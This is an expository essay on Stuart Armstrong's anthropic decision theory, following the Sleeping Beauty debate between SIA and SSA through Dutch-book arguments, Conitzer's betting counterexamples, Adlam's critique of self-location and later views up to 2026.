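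To show how ADT deals with differences between agents, Armstrong returns to the Beauties who serve a cause and gives each an independent 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value. Below £2/3 both kinds of Beauty want the joint purchase, and above £2/3 plus 5p neither does, so at those prices the belief "we will decide alike" is self-confirming. Between those prices it can be false. If the price is 68p and both agents hold the belief, an ordinary Beauty expects the joint purchase to lose 2p and refuses, while one who values the coupon more expects a gain and buys. The belief is therefore false whenever there is one Beauty of each kind. If they drop the belief and each considers only her own coupon, neither will pay more than 55p, so both refuse, and they decide alike because they no longer assume that they will.

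Armstrong would also like the agents to cooperate at the prices in between, but there each would prefer a different linking. It isn't clear whether they should choose one before or after finding out whether they like the colour. The choice becomes a negotiation over who gets more of the gains, which Armstrong leaves unresolved. He says ADT is incomplete without a fair, or at least agreed, way to divide gains, so he doesn't present this part of the theory as an account of how agents ought to decide. Identical Beauties avoid the problem because neither can expect to gain at the other's expense when both follow the same strategy. Most agents who might want to cooperate are less alike, so the gap is large.

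### The Presumptuous Philosopher and Doomsday

Bostrom invented the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment to show that SIA can have absurd consequences. In it, the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physics gives no reason to prefer either. Before physicists run an experiment to find out which is true, a philosopher announces that SIA makes the larger universe almost certain. He will bet on it at a trillion trillion to one, even against strong experimental evidence.

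Armstrong supposes that there is one such philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger because, he points out, SIA would give even odds if there were just one in either universe. The philosopher would be a trillion trillion times more likely to exist in the larger universe, but this would be cancelled out by his being a trillion trillion times less likely to be that particular observer there.

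Let *N* be a trillion trillion, and suppose a ticket that pays £1 if the universe is large costs £*p*. A selfish philosopher gains 1 − *p* in the large universe and loses *p* in the small one. He doesn't care about the other philosophers' winnings, so he bets at even odds. A total utilitarian gains *N*(1 − *p*) in the large universe, because all the philosophers bet alike. He should pay any price below *N*/(*N* + 1), and so accept odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong thinks this is no stranger than any other case of maximising expected utility with huge stakes and tiny probabilities. If some philosophers are selfish and others altruistic, the altruists don't count the selfish ones' winnings as results of their own choice, because philosophers with such different aims would decide differently even if they believed they would decide alike.

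Armstrong attributes the even odds to selfish philosophers in general, but they apply only to the psychologically selfish, one of the two kinds he has just distinguished. Suppose there are *N* possible philosophers and the small universe contains one of them, chosen at random. A physically selfish philosopher disregards the small universes that contain someone else, so his expected gain is 1/2 × (1 − *p*) − 1/(2*N*) × *p*, and he bets at a trillion trillion to one, just as the altruist does. He can't explain his odds by saying that the other philosophers' winnings matter to him, so for the physically selfish, at least, ADT has not removed the paradox. Beluga recognised in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* that the paradox could count against a selfish price of £2/3, but didn't find the objection very strong.

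The Doomsday argument uses SSA to conclude that humanity will probably die out soon, since we are more likely to be among the humans born so far if few more will follow. Under ADT, an average utilitarian would rather receive £1 if an unrelated event occurs than £1 if humanity survives, even when the two are equally probable, because £1 raises the average more in a smaller population. Armstrong treats this preference as a quirk of her values, not a reason to expect extinction.

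Armstrong later applied the same translation to other puzzles in *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, where he argues that they feel much less counterintuitive when treated as questions about values rather than probabilities.

### Has the dispute moved into the utility function?

Some critics think ADT only moves the old dispute elsewhere. One argued that if a coin determines whether someone will be copied, her confidence that all the copies will act together doesn't help her decide whether to value their wellbeing in the SIA way, the SSA way or some other way. Another, a commenter named Manfred, argued that a selfish person still has to reason anthropically to turn "what I want" into payoffs that an outsider could add up.

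In 2011 Manfred also found a problem with Armstrong's early form of the third principle. Suppose the incubator's coin is tossed twice, and nobody is created after heads then tails, but one person is created after each of the other three results. As before, a person could be in three equally likely situations, one where the first toss is heads and two where it is tails. But nobody now shares a world, so averaging has no effect and the average utilitarian's price rises from £1/2 to £2/3. Armstrong answered that an average utilitarian naturally cares who else is in her world, and he strengthened the principle so that it compares only set-ups with the same number of people in each world. This saves the principle, but it also means that a psychologically selfish person will pay more for a coupon if her copy is in another possible world than if the copy is in the next room, which is odd for someone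 who claims not to care about the copy.

Wei Dai's objection in the same discussion involves no copies. An experimenter takes a hundred people off the street, tosses a coin, tells ninety-nine of them how it landed and tells the last one the opposite. A selfish person who hears "heads" should presumably pay up to 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. But suppose she averages over everyone who heard the same word, as Wei Dai took the 2011 rule to require. If the ticket's price is *x* dollars, she gains 1 − *x* on average after heads and loses *x* after tails, so she will pay only 50 cents. Armstrong replied that averaging over all hundred people gives 99 cents, since ninety-nine would gain after heads and only one would lose after tails. That is the right price, but he had to choose the right group to average over, just as a defender of SSA has to choose the right reference class. A person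 who cares only about one particular human being, herself, doesn't have to choose a group. She would hear "heads" in 99% of heads cases and 1% of tails cases, so she would pay 99 cents.

The critics are therefore right about some agents more than others. Someone who serves a cause knows what she wants without considering copies, and her price of £2/3 follows from that, a fair coin and a plan she can make on Sunday. A selfish person has to decide in what sense she is selfish, and her answer determines her odds much as a choice between SSA and SIA would have determined her probability. Armstrong thinks people should settle such questions by starting from their preferences and using those to work out a useful concept of identity. But a person who has never considered whether she would care about a copy in a world where she doesn't exist may have no preference to start from.

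## Does the argument show that anthropic probabilities are unnecessary?

In the abstract of the 2012 report, Armstrong claims only that anthropic probabilities aren't enough to determine a decision, which also depends on altruism and on how decisions are linked. Those probabilities could still have right answers. The chance of rain has one, even though whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet. By 2014 Armstrong held a much stronger view. He doubted that anthropic probabilities meant anything at all, and thought it made no difference whether heads "really" had a probability of 1/3 or 1/2.

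Anthropic decision theory (ADT) partly supports Armstrong's case, since an agent who follows it can make decisions without anthropic probabilities. But people also use probabilities to describe what they believe. To show that there is no right answer, Armstrong also needs to show that none of the usual reasons for using probabilities favours either SIA or SSA over the other.

### Frequency, calibration and Cox's theorem

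Calibration is as ambiguous as long-run frequency, which depends on whether one counts awakenings or runs of the experiment. A well-calibrated person who gives something a probability of 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, but Armstrong asks in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* whether this means half of her estimates or half of the trials.

Suppose Beauty states a probability *p* for heads whenever she wakes, and her penalty is the square of her error. The penalty is (1 − *p*)² after heads and *p*² at each awakening after tails. If she wants the lowest expected total penalty, she minimises 1/2 × (1 − *p*)² + 1/2 × 2*p*², and her best answer is 1/3. If she averages the penalties within each run, the factor of two disappears and her best answer is 1/2.

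Armstrong doesn't think intuition can break the tie. Our sense of being one person over time evolved because it helps us plan, and it stops us from jumping out of windows expecting someone else to hit the ground. Our ancestors never met duplicates or amnesia potions, so we have no reason to trust that sense in such cases.

Cox's theorem, from 1946, gives a more abstract reason to use probabilities. It shows that anyone whose degrees of belief meet certain consistency conditions must follow the rules of probability. But people can follow those rules with different starting probabilities, as the halfer and the thirder do. Each agent's probabilities add up to one, and both agents revise them in the ordinary way on learning that it is Monday.

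This is a weak reason for thinking that neither is right. Two doctors can obey Cox's theorem and disagree about a patient, yet there is still a fact about what is wrong with him. Armstrong would answer again that sharing evidence can lead the doctors to agree, but not a halfer and a thirder. But the halfer and the thirder both give heads 1/2 on Sunday and disagree only when Beauty wakes, and there is a standard test of whether someone changes her probabilities sensibly.

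### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers in 2004, and Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, gives the figures. Before Beauty goes to sleep, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for 15 that pays 30 on tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a ticket for 10 that pays 20 on heads. A halfer who considers only today's ticket thinks all these prices are fair, and would want to buy at a tiny discount. She spends 25 and receives 20 if the coin lands heads, and spends 35 and receives 30 if it lands tails, so she loses 5 either way. A thirder avoids the loss because she values each later ticket at only 20/3.

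Hitchcock also showed how such a test can be unfair. Suppose the bookmaker sells a thirder a ticket on Sunday for 15 that pays 30 on heads, and another on Monday for 20 that pays 30 on tails. She loses 5 either way, but only because someone who knows the day keeps him from selling the second ticket again on Tuesday. If he lost track of the days as she does and sold it at every awakening, she would gain 5 on tails. And if she knew that he sold it only on Mondays, she could infer the day from his offer and would refuse it.

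A halfer can escape Hitchcock's original bets by following EDT. She would buy twice after tails, so she expects to gain 10 after heads but lose 20 after tails, and she refuses. In 2010 the philosopher Rachael Briggs proved more generally that if Beauty has the same information at every awakening, no one can make a Dutch book against a halfer who follows EDT or a thirder who follows CDT. The reason is the same as in the coupon bet, where these two agents would pay the same price.

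Armstrong objects that arguments of this kind assume something about how the copies value each other. In Hitchcock's example, Beauty loses 5 after tails because she wins 15 on Sunday's ticket and loses 10 on Monday and another 10 on Tuesday. But if each Beauty cares only about her own winnings, Monday's Beauty has a fair bet, gaining 10 after heads and losing 10 after tails, and nobody suffers the combined loss. Armstrong concludes that the failure of Dutch books to decide between SIA and SSA is one of the strongest signs that probability is the wrong tool here.

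His objection works well for strangers in an incubator. It is less convincing for the original Beauty, who presumably cares about her total winnings across awakenings. For her, Hitchcock's bets count against being a halfer who follows CDT. Whether bets can rule out SSA depends on how well EDT protects a halfer from them.

### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Beauty can still face a sure loss if her information varies. Kai Draper and Joel Pust noticed in 2008 that a bookmaker can exploit some halfers by telling them that it is Monday before offering a bet. An ordinary halfer then raises her probability of heads to 2/3, so she would pay 20 for a ticket worth 30 on heads. Together with Hitchcock's Sunday ticket, this loses her 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Double halfers avoid this loss by keeping heads at 1/2 even after learning the day, but to do so they must give up the ordinary rule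 for updating.

Conitzer goes further, with a set of bets that guarantees a loss for anyone who follows EDT. Beauty now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and forgets Monday as before. A fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. She can rule out only the run in which she sees black and then grey. Three equally likely runs remain, each with two awakenings, one of them in a white room. Halfers and thirders therefore agree that each run has probability 1/3 and that "opposite" has probability 2/3. The same holds if she wakes in a black room.

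On Sunday the bookmaker sells her a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin lands grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another ticket for 24 that pays 33 if the coin landed the opposite way.

| Beauty's gain if she buys every ticket | Grey | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket | 22 | −20 |
| Tickets in white or black rooms | −24 | 9 + 9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

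Everyone should buy the Sunday ticket, which is worth 21 on average. A causal Beauty refuses the other tickets, because a 2/3 chance of 33 is worth only 22. An evidential Beauty in a white room reasons that she would make the same choice in a black one. She expects to gain 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she buys, and loses 2 overall. She goes wrong by counting the black-room ticket in the run where it would win after ruling out the run where it would lose.

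A halfer could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer replies that a brain examination might have shown her that the colour has no effect on her decisions. She could also leave grey rooms out of her reference class. That would return the probability of "opposite" to 1/2, and she would refuse the ticket. But she would then be choosing the class to suit the bets on offer, which Conitzer finds hard to accept. Two women with a joint account can lose money in the same way, without amnesia, if one wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black ones.

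Armstrong's claim that EDT with SSA generally matches CDT with SIA therefore fails here, even though nobody disagrees about the probabilities. As in the three-room counterexample, the two match only if Beauty might be any of the people whose decisions are linked to hers. A Beauty in a white room knows she isn't in a black one, but the decisions made in the two rooms are still linked.

Conitzer's bets do not undermine ADT itself. Planning on Sunday with two fair coins, Beauty sees that buying in the coloured rooms gains 18 half the time and loses 24 the other half, so she decides to refuse. The bets weaken one of Armstrong's arguments for giving up anthropic probabilities, but they also show the advantage of making decisions without them.

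### Do winnings reveal the right probability?

Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015) gives some support to thirders' beliefs about their own place in the world ("de se" beliefs). It considers additive problems, in which each awakening adds a separate amount to the total payout and what Beauty does in one awakening doesn't affect the others. Conitzer proves that in these problems a thirder who follows CDT always maximises the average payout as calculated on Sunday, because the thirder's calculation and Sunday's both weight each awakening by the non-anthropic probability of its world.

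A halfer who follows causal decision theory can choose the option that earns less on average. Suppose pressing left earns 3 if the coin landed heads, and pressing right earns 2 at each awakening if it landed tails. The halfer calculates an expected gain of 3/2 for left and 1 for right, and so presses left. But tails leads to two awakenings, so pressing right would earn an average of 2 per run, against 3/2 for left. The thirder calculates 1 for left and 4/3 for right, and so presses right.

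Conitzer doesn't think this settles the dispute, partly because a halfer may stop caring about Sunday's average once she is awake. He also shows that winnings can mislead when the problem isn't additive. Suppose Beauty is certain to wake three times, and presses left or right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it all three times. If she follows CDT and believes that her other two choices match each other, pressing right is always worth $100 more than pressing left. She therefore presses right every time and gets $100, although she would have received $200 by always pressing left. No one disputes her probabilities, which are 1/3 for each day.

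Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. After heads the game is the same as before, and after tails she receives $100 each time she presses left. If she uses the correct probability, she still presses right and averages $99. If she absurdly believed that tails was 99% likely, she would press left and average $201.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer Beauty's probability from her winnings, but it also affects Armstrong's inference. If a person can win more by betting on a plainly wrong probability, then the fact that betting doesn't settle between 1/3 and 1/2 doesn't show that neither is right. Armstrong could reply that the error about the biased coin is clear from frequencies, since heads accounts for 99% of both runs and awakenings. His case would then rest on the ambiguity of frequencies rather than on betting.

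### What should Beauty expect to see?

Probabilities may also have a use apart from decisions. In the 2014 discussion, Manfred argued that they represent what a person expects to see when she looks outside, and that if "the internet says it's Monday" is a meaningful event, its probability must be meaningful too. lackofcheese shared Armstrong's suspicion of anthropic probabilities in decision theory but thought this left open how strongly someone should anticipate an experience.

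The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who defends SIA, gave a similar reason in 2021 for not basing his case on bets. A halfer who follows EDT might demand a gain of $20 on heads to risk $10 on tails, because after tails a copy she cares about would also lose $10. She could still leave the room expecting to see heads with the same confidence as after any other toss. For Carlsmith, what she believes is distinct from what she cares about, just as believing that a dog exists is distinct from loving it. He considers without dismissing the reply that expecting is itself a small bet, in which both copies stake a little pleasure or disappointment. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* also rejects judging beliefs only by the decisions they produce.

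Armstrong often wonders whether anticipation means anything in these cases. Suppose ten identical copies of him exist, and nine see one thing while the tenth sees another. He could assign a 10% probability to seeing what the tenth copy sees. But if identical copies don't count as separate people, 50% seems just as reasonable. Or suppose two identical copies will soon merge into one. Does each have a 50% chance of dying? lackofcheese didn't think so, because both would continue as the same person, and added that a correct theory of personal identity might answer all such questions.

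These examples show that it can be unclear how many people there are. But in Sleeping Beauty the number of awakenings is clear, and so is the date in the newspaper outside her door, so Armstrong's doubts about merging copies don't show that she has nothing definite to expect. This objection doesn't tell us what she should expect, though, because anyone who asks how often she will find heads still has to decide whether to count awakenings or runs of the experiment.

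### Adlam on caring and belief

*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) gives a more systematic reason to doubt that such expectations have a right answer. Adlam distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about one's place in the world. In the first kind, someone who wakes without a clock doesn't know the time, but biological processes determined when she woke, so evidence about sleep can guide her. In the second, pure kind, a person knows all the physical facts, including that she has an exact duplicate, but doesn't know which of the two she is. No physical process put her in one body rather than the other, so no evidence about such a process can help.

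Adlam argues that in pure cases the probabilities a person bets with simply encode her goals. Suppose an experimenter makes five copies of someone, destroys the original, and assigns the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 to the copies. They spend a year in comas, fed in proportion to their numbers, and then each bets on which number she has before she can notice her weight. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should bet on 1. If they care about winnings in proportion to body mass, they should bet on 10, as though that number were the most probable. No experiment could show that either set of probabilities was wrong, because each follows directly from what the copies want.

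Adlam extends the argument to belief itself. Saying that a rule leads to true beliefs requires saying for whom, and that choice already determines which probabilities do best. This challenges Carlsmith more directly than any of the betting arguments do, because it applies even to someone who only wants to know the truth.

But the argument gives Armstrong only limited support on Sleeping Beauty. Halfers and thirders already agree on the pure question, which is whether today is Monday or Tuesday given that the coin landed tails. Both assign 1/2 to each day. They disagree about the probability that the coin landed heads, and how it landed is a fact about the world. Adlam sets mixed cases like this aside, but remarks in a footnote that the double halfers' answer seems to follow from the argument. If so, the question about the coin has a right answer, which is that the probability of heads is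 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday.

### Armstrong's later views

Armstrong's position has changed since the 2017 paper. In *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, from 2018, he still argued that anthropic probability is "not a coherent concept". Suppose someone will be duplicated immediately if a coin lands tails, or a minute later if it lands heads. Under SIA, she should give tails odds of two to one during that minute and even odds afterwards. She knows in advance which way her probability will move, although she will learn nothing surprising. One reply is that she loses information, because during the minute she knows that she is the original if the coin landed heads, and she no longer knows this afterwards.

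More strangely, under SSA a person's decision can change the probability of a coin toss that has already happened. Suppose the coin creates one person after heads and ten after tails, and one of them knows she is the last. Under SSA, she should favour heads by ten to one. Suppose she also has a lever that will create nine more people if the coin landed heads. If those people belong to her reference class, pulling the lever brings the odds back to even.

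In 2019 Armstrong replaced his claim that there was no answer with the claim that there were several questions. In 2021 he argued that each theory of anthropic probability answers a different question about proportions. He begins with a driver in a dark tunnel who hears on the radio that there are 99 cars in the right lane and one in the left. Her probability of being in the left lane is 1%, and every way of calculating it gives the same result. In his next case, a coin toss determines whether the tunnel contains one person (heads) or 99 (tails). If we pool everyone who might exist, 1% are in the heads world, which is SIA's answer. If we take the proportion within each world and then average across worlds, we get 1/2, which is SSA's answer when nobody else is in the reference class. He suggests that people feel each must be the true probability because the two questions have the same answer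 in ordinary life.

He uses this to rebut the Doomsday argument. Suppose there are equal chances of a world with 10, 100 or 1,000 people, who occupy numbered rooms starting from Room 1. In every world, 90% of the people are among the last 90%. But only half of the people who might find themselves in Room 100 are among the last 90%, because that room comes last in the world of 100 and falls in the first 10% in the world of 1,000. The argument appears to work because it moves from one proportion to the other while using the word "probability" for both.

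Memory would not reveal which question matters, though a critic of the 2019 version thought it might. He suggested that if copying happened constantly, a person could look back and see which rule had fitted her experience. But what people typically remember depends on how we count them. Suppose a coin is tossed many times, and everyone is duplicated after each tails but not after heads. In a typical world, people remember tails about half the time, but among the copies pooled from all possible worlds, most remember tails about two thirds of the time.

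Armstrong's newer view is easier to defend than his claim that these probabilities are meaningless, since it gives each rule a correct use. But it doesn't satisfy someone who wants to know how strongly to expect heads, because Armstrong would ask her which proportion she means, and that is what she wants to find out.

He has also narrowed the dispute. He argued in 2021 that when no one has an exact duplicate, SIA is just ordinary updating on the fact that one exists. A person multiplies the prior probability of each theory by the chance that she would exist if it were true, then rescales, just as an outsider would on learning that she exists. This gives a definite answer to many practical questions about past risks or life on other planets, but it doesn't resolve the Sleeping Beauty problem.

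### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent writers disagree about whether anthropic reasoning needs special rules. *Antropocentric Bias*, a 2025 paper, argues that the methods of anthropic reasoning don't connect with how statisticians handle selection effects, and that once its hidden assumptions are made explicit, anthropic reasoning has no distinctive role in probabilistic inference. This objection is broader than Adlam's, which doesn't apply to ordinary uncertainty about what time it is or where one is.

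Schwarz takes nearly the opposite view in *The tyranny of the objective*, a 2026 blog post. He argues that all ordinary belief is from a perspective. We learn that it is raining here and now, and only then infer that it rains somewhere in the history of the world. On this view, beliefs about one's own place are the normal kind, and philosophers go wrong by starting with impersonal probabilities and adding special rules for beliefs about one's place.

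Schwarz applies this to an argument by Yoaav Isaacs, John Hawthorne and Jeffrey Sanford Russell that our evidence supports the existence of many universes. Suppose, for example, that each universe has a 20% chance of containing an observer. The chance of exactly one inhabited universe is 20% if there is one universe and 32% if there are two. If an observer's evidence is equally likely with or without a second, empty universe, it seems to favour two universes. Schwarz objects that these figures make sense only if the observer's prior also covers places with nobody in them. But then a second, empty universe makes her evidence less likely, because she might have been "located" there. If she splits the prior equally between the two places, the 32% falls to 16%. Adding the 4% chance that both are inhabited gives 20%, the same as with one universe, so her evidence favours neither hypothesis.

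He doesn't claim to have solved the harder puzzles, but his view is awkward for Armstrong, who treats non-anthropic probabilities as a starting point everyone can share. Carlsmith raised a related worry in 2021. An agent who acts as she would have planned in advance needs probabilities to plan with, and those may already depend on anthropic questions. This hardly matters in Sleeping Beauty, because everyone agrees on Sunday that the coin is fair. Someone who wonders how many universes there are has no earlier point at which the probabilities were agreed, and all her evidence comes from observers who had to exist to collect it.
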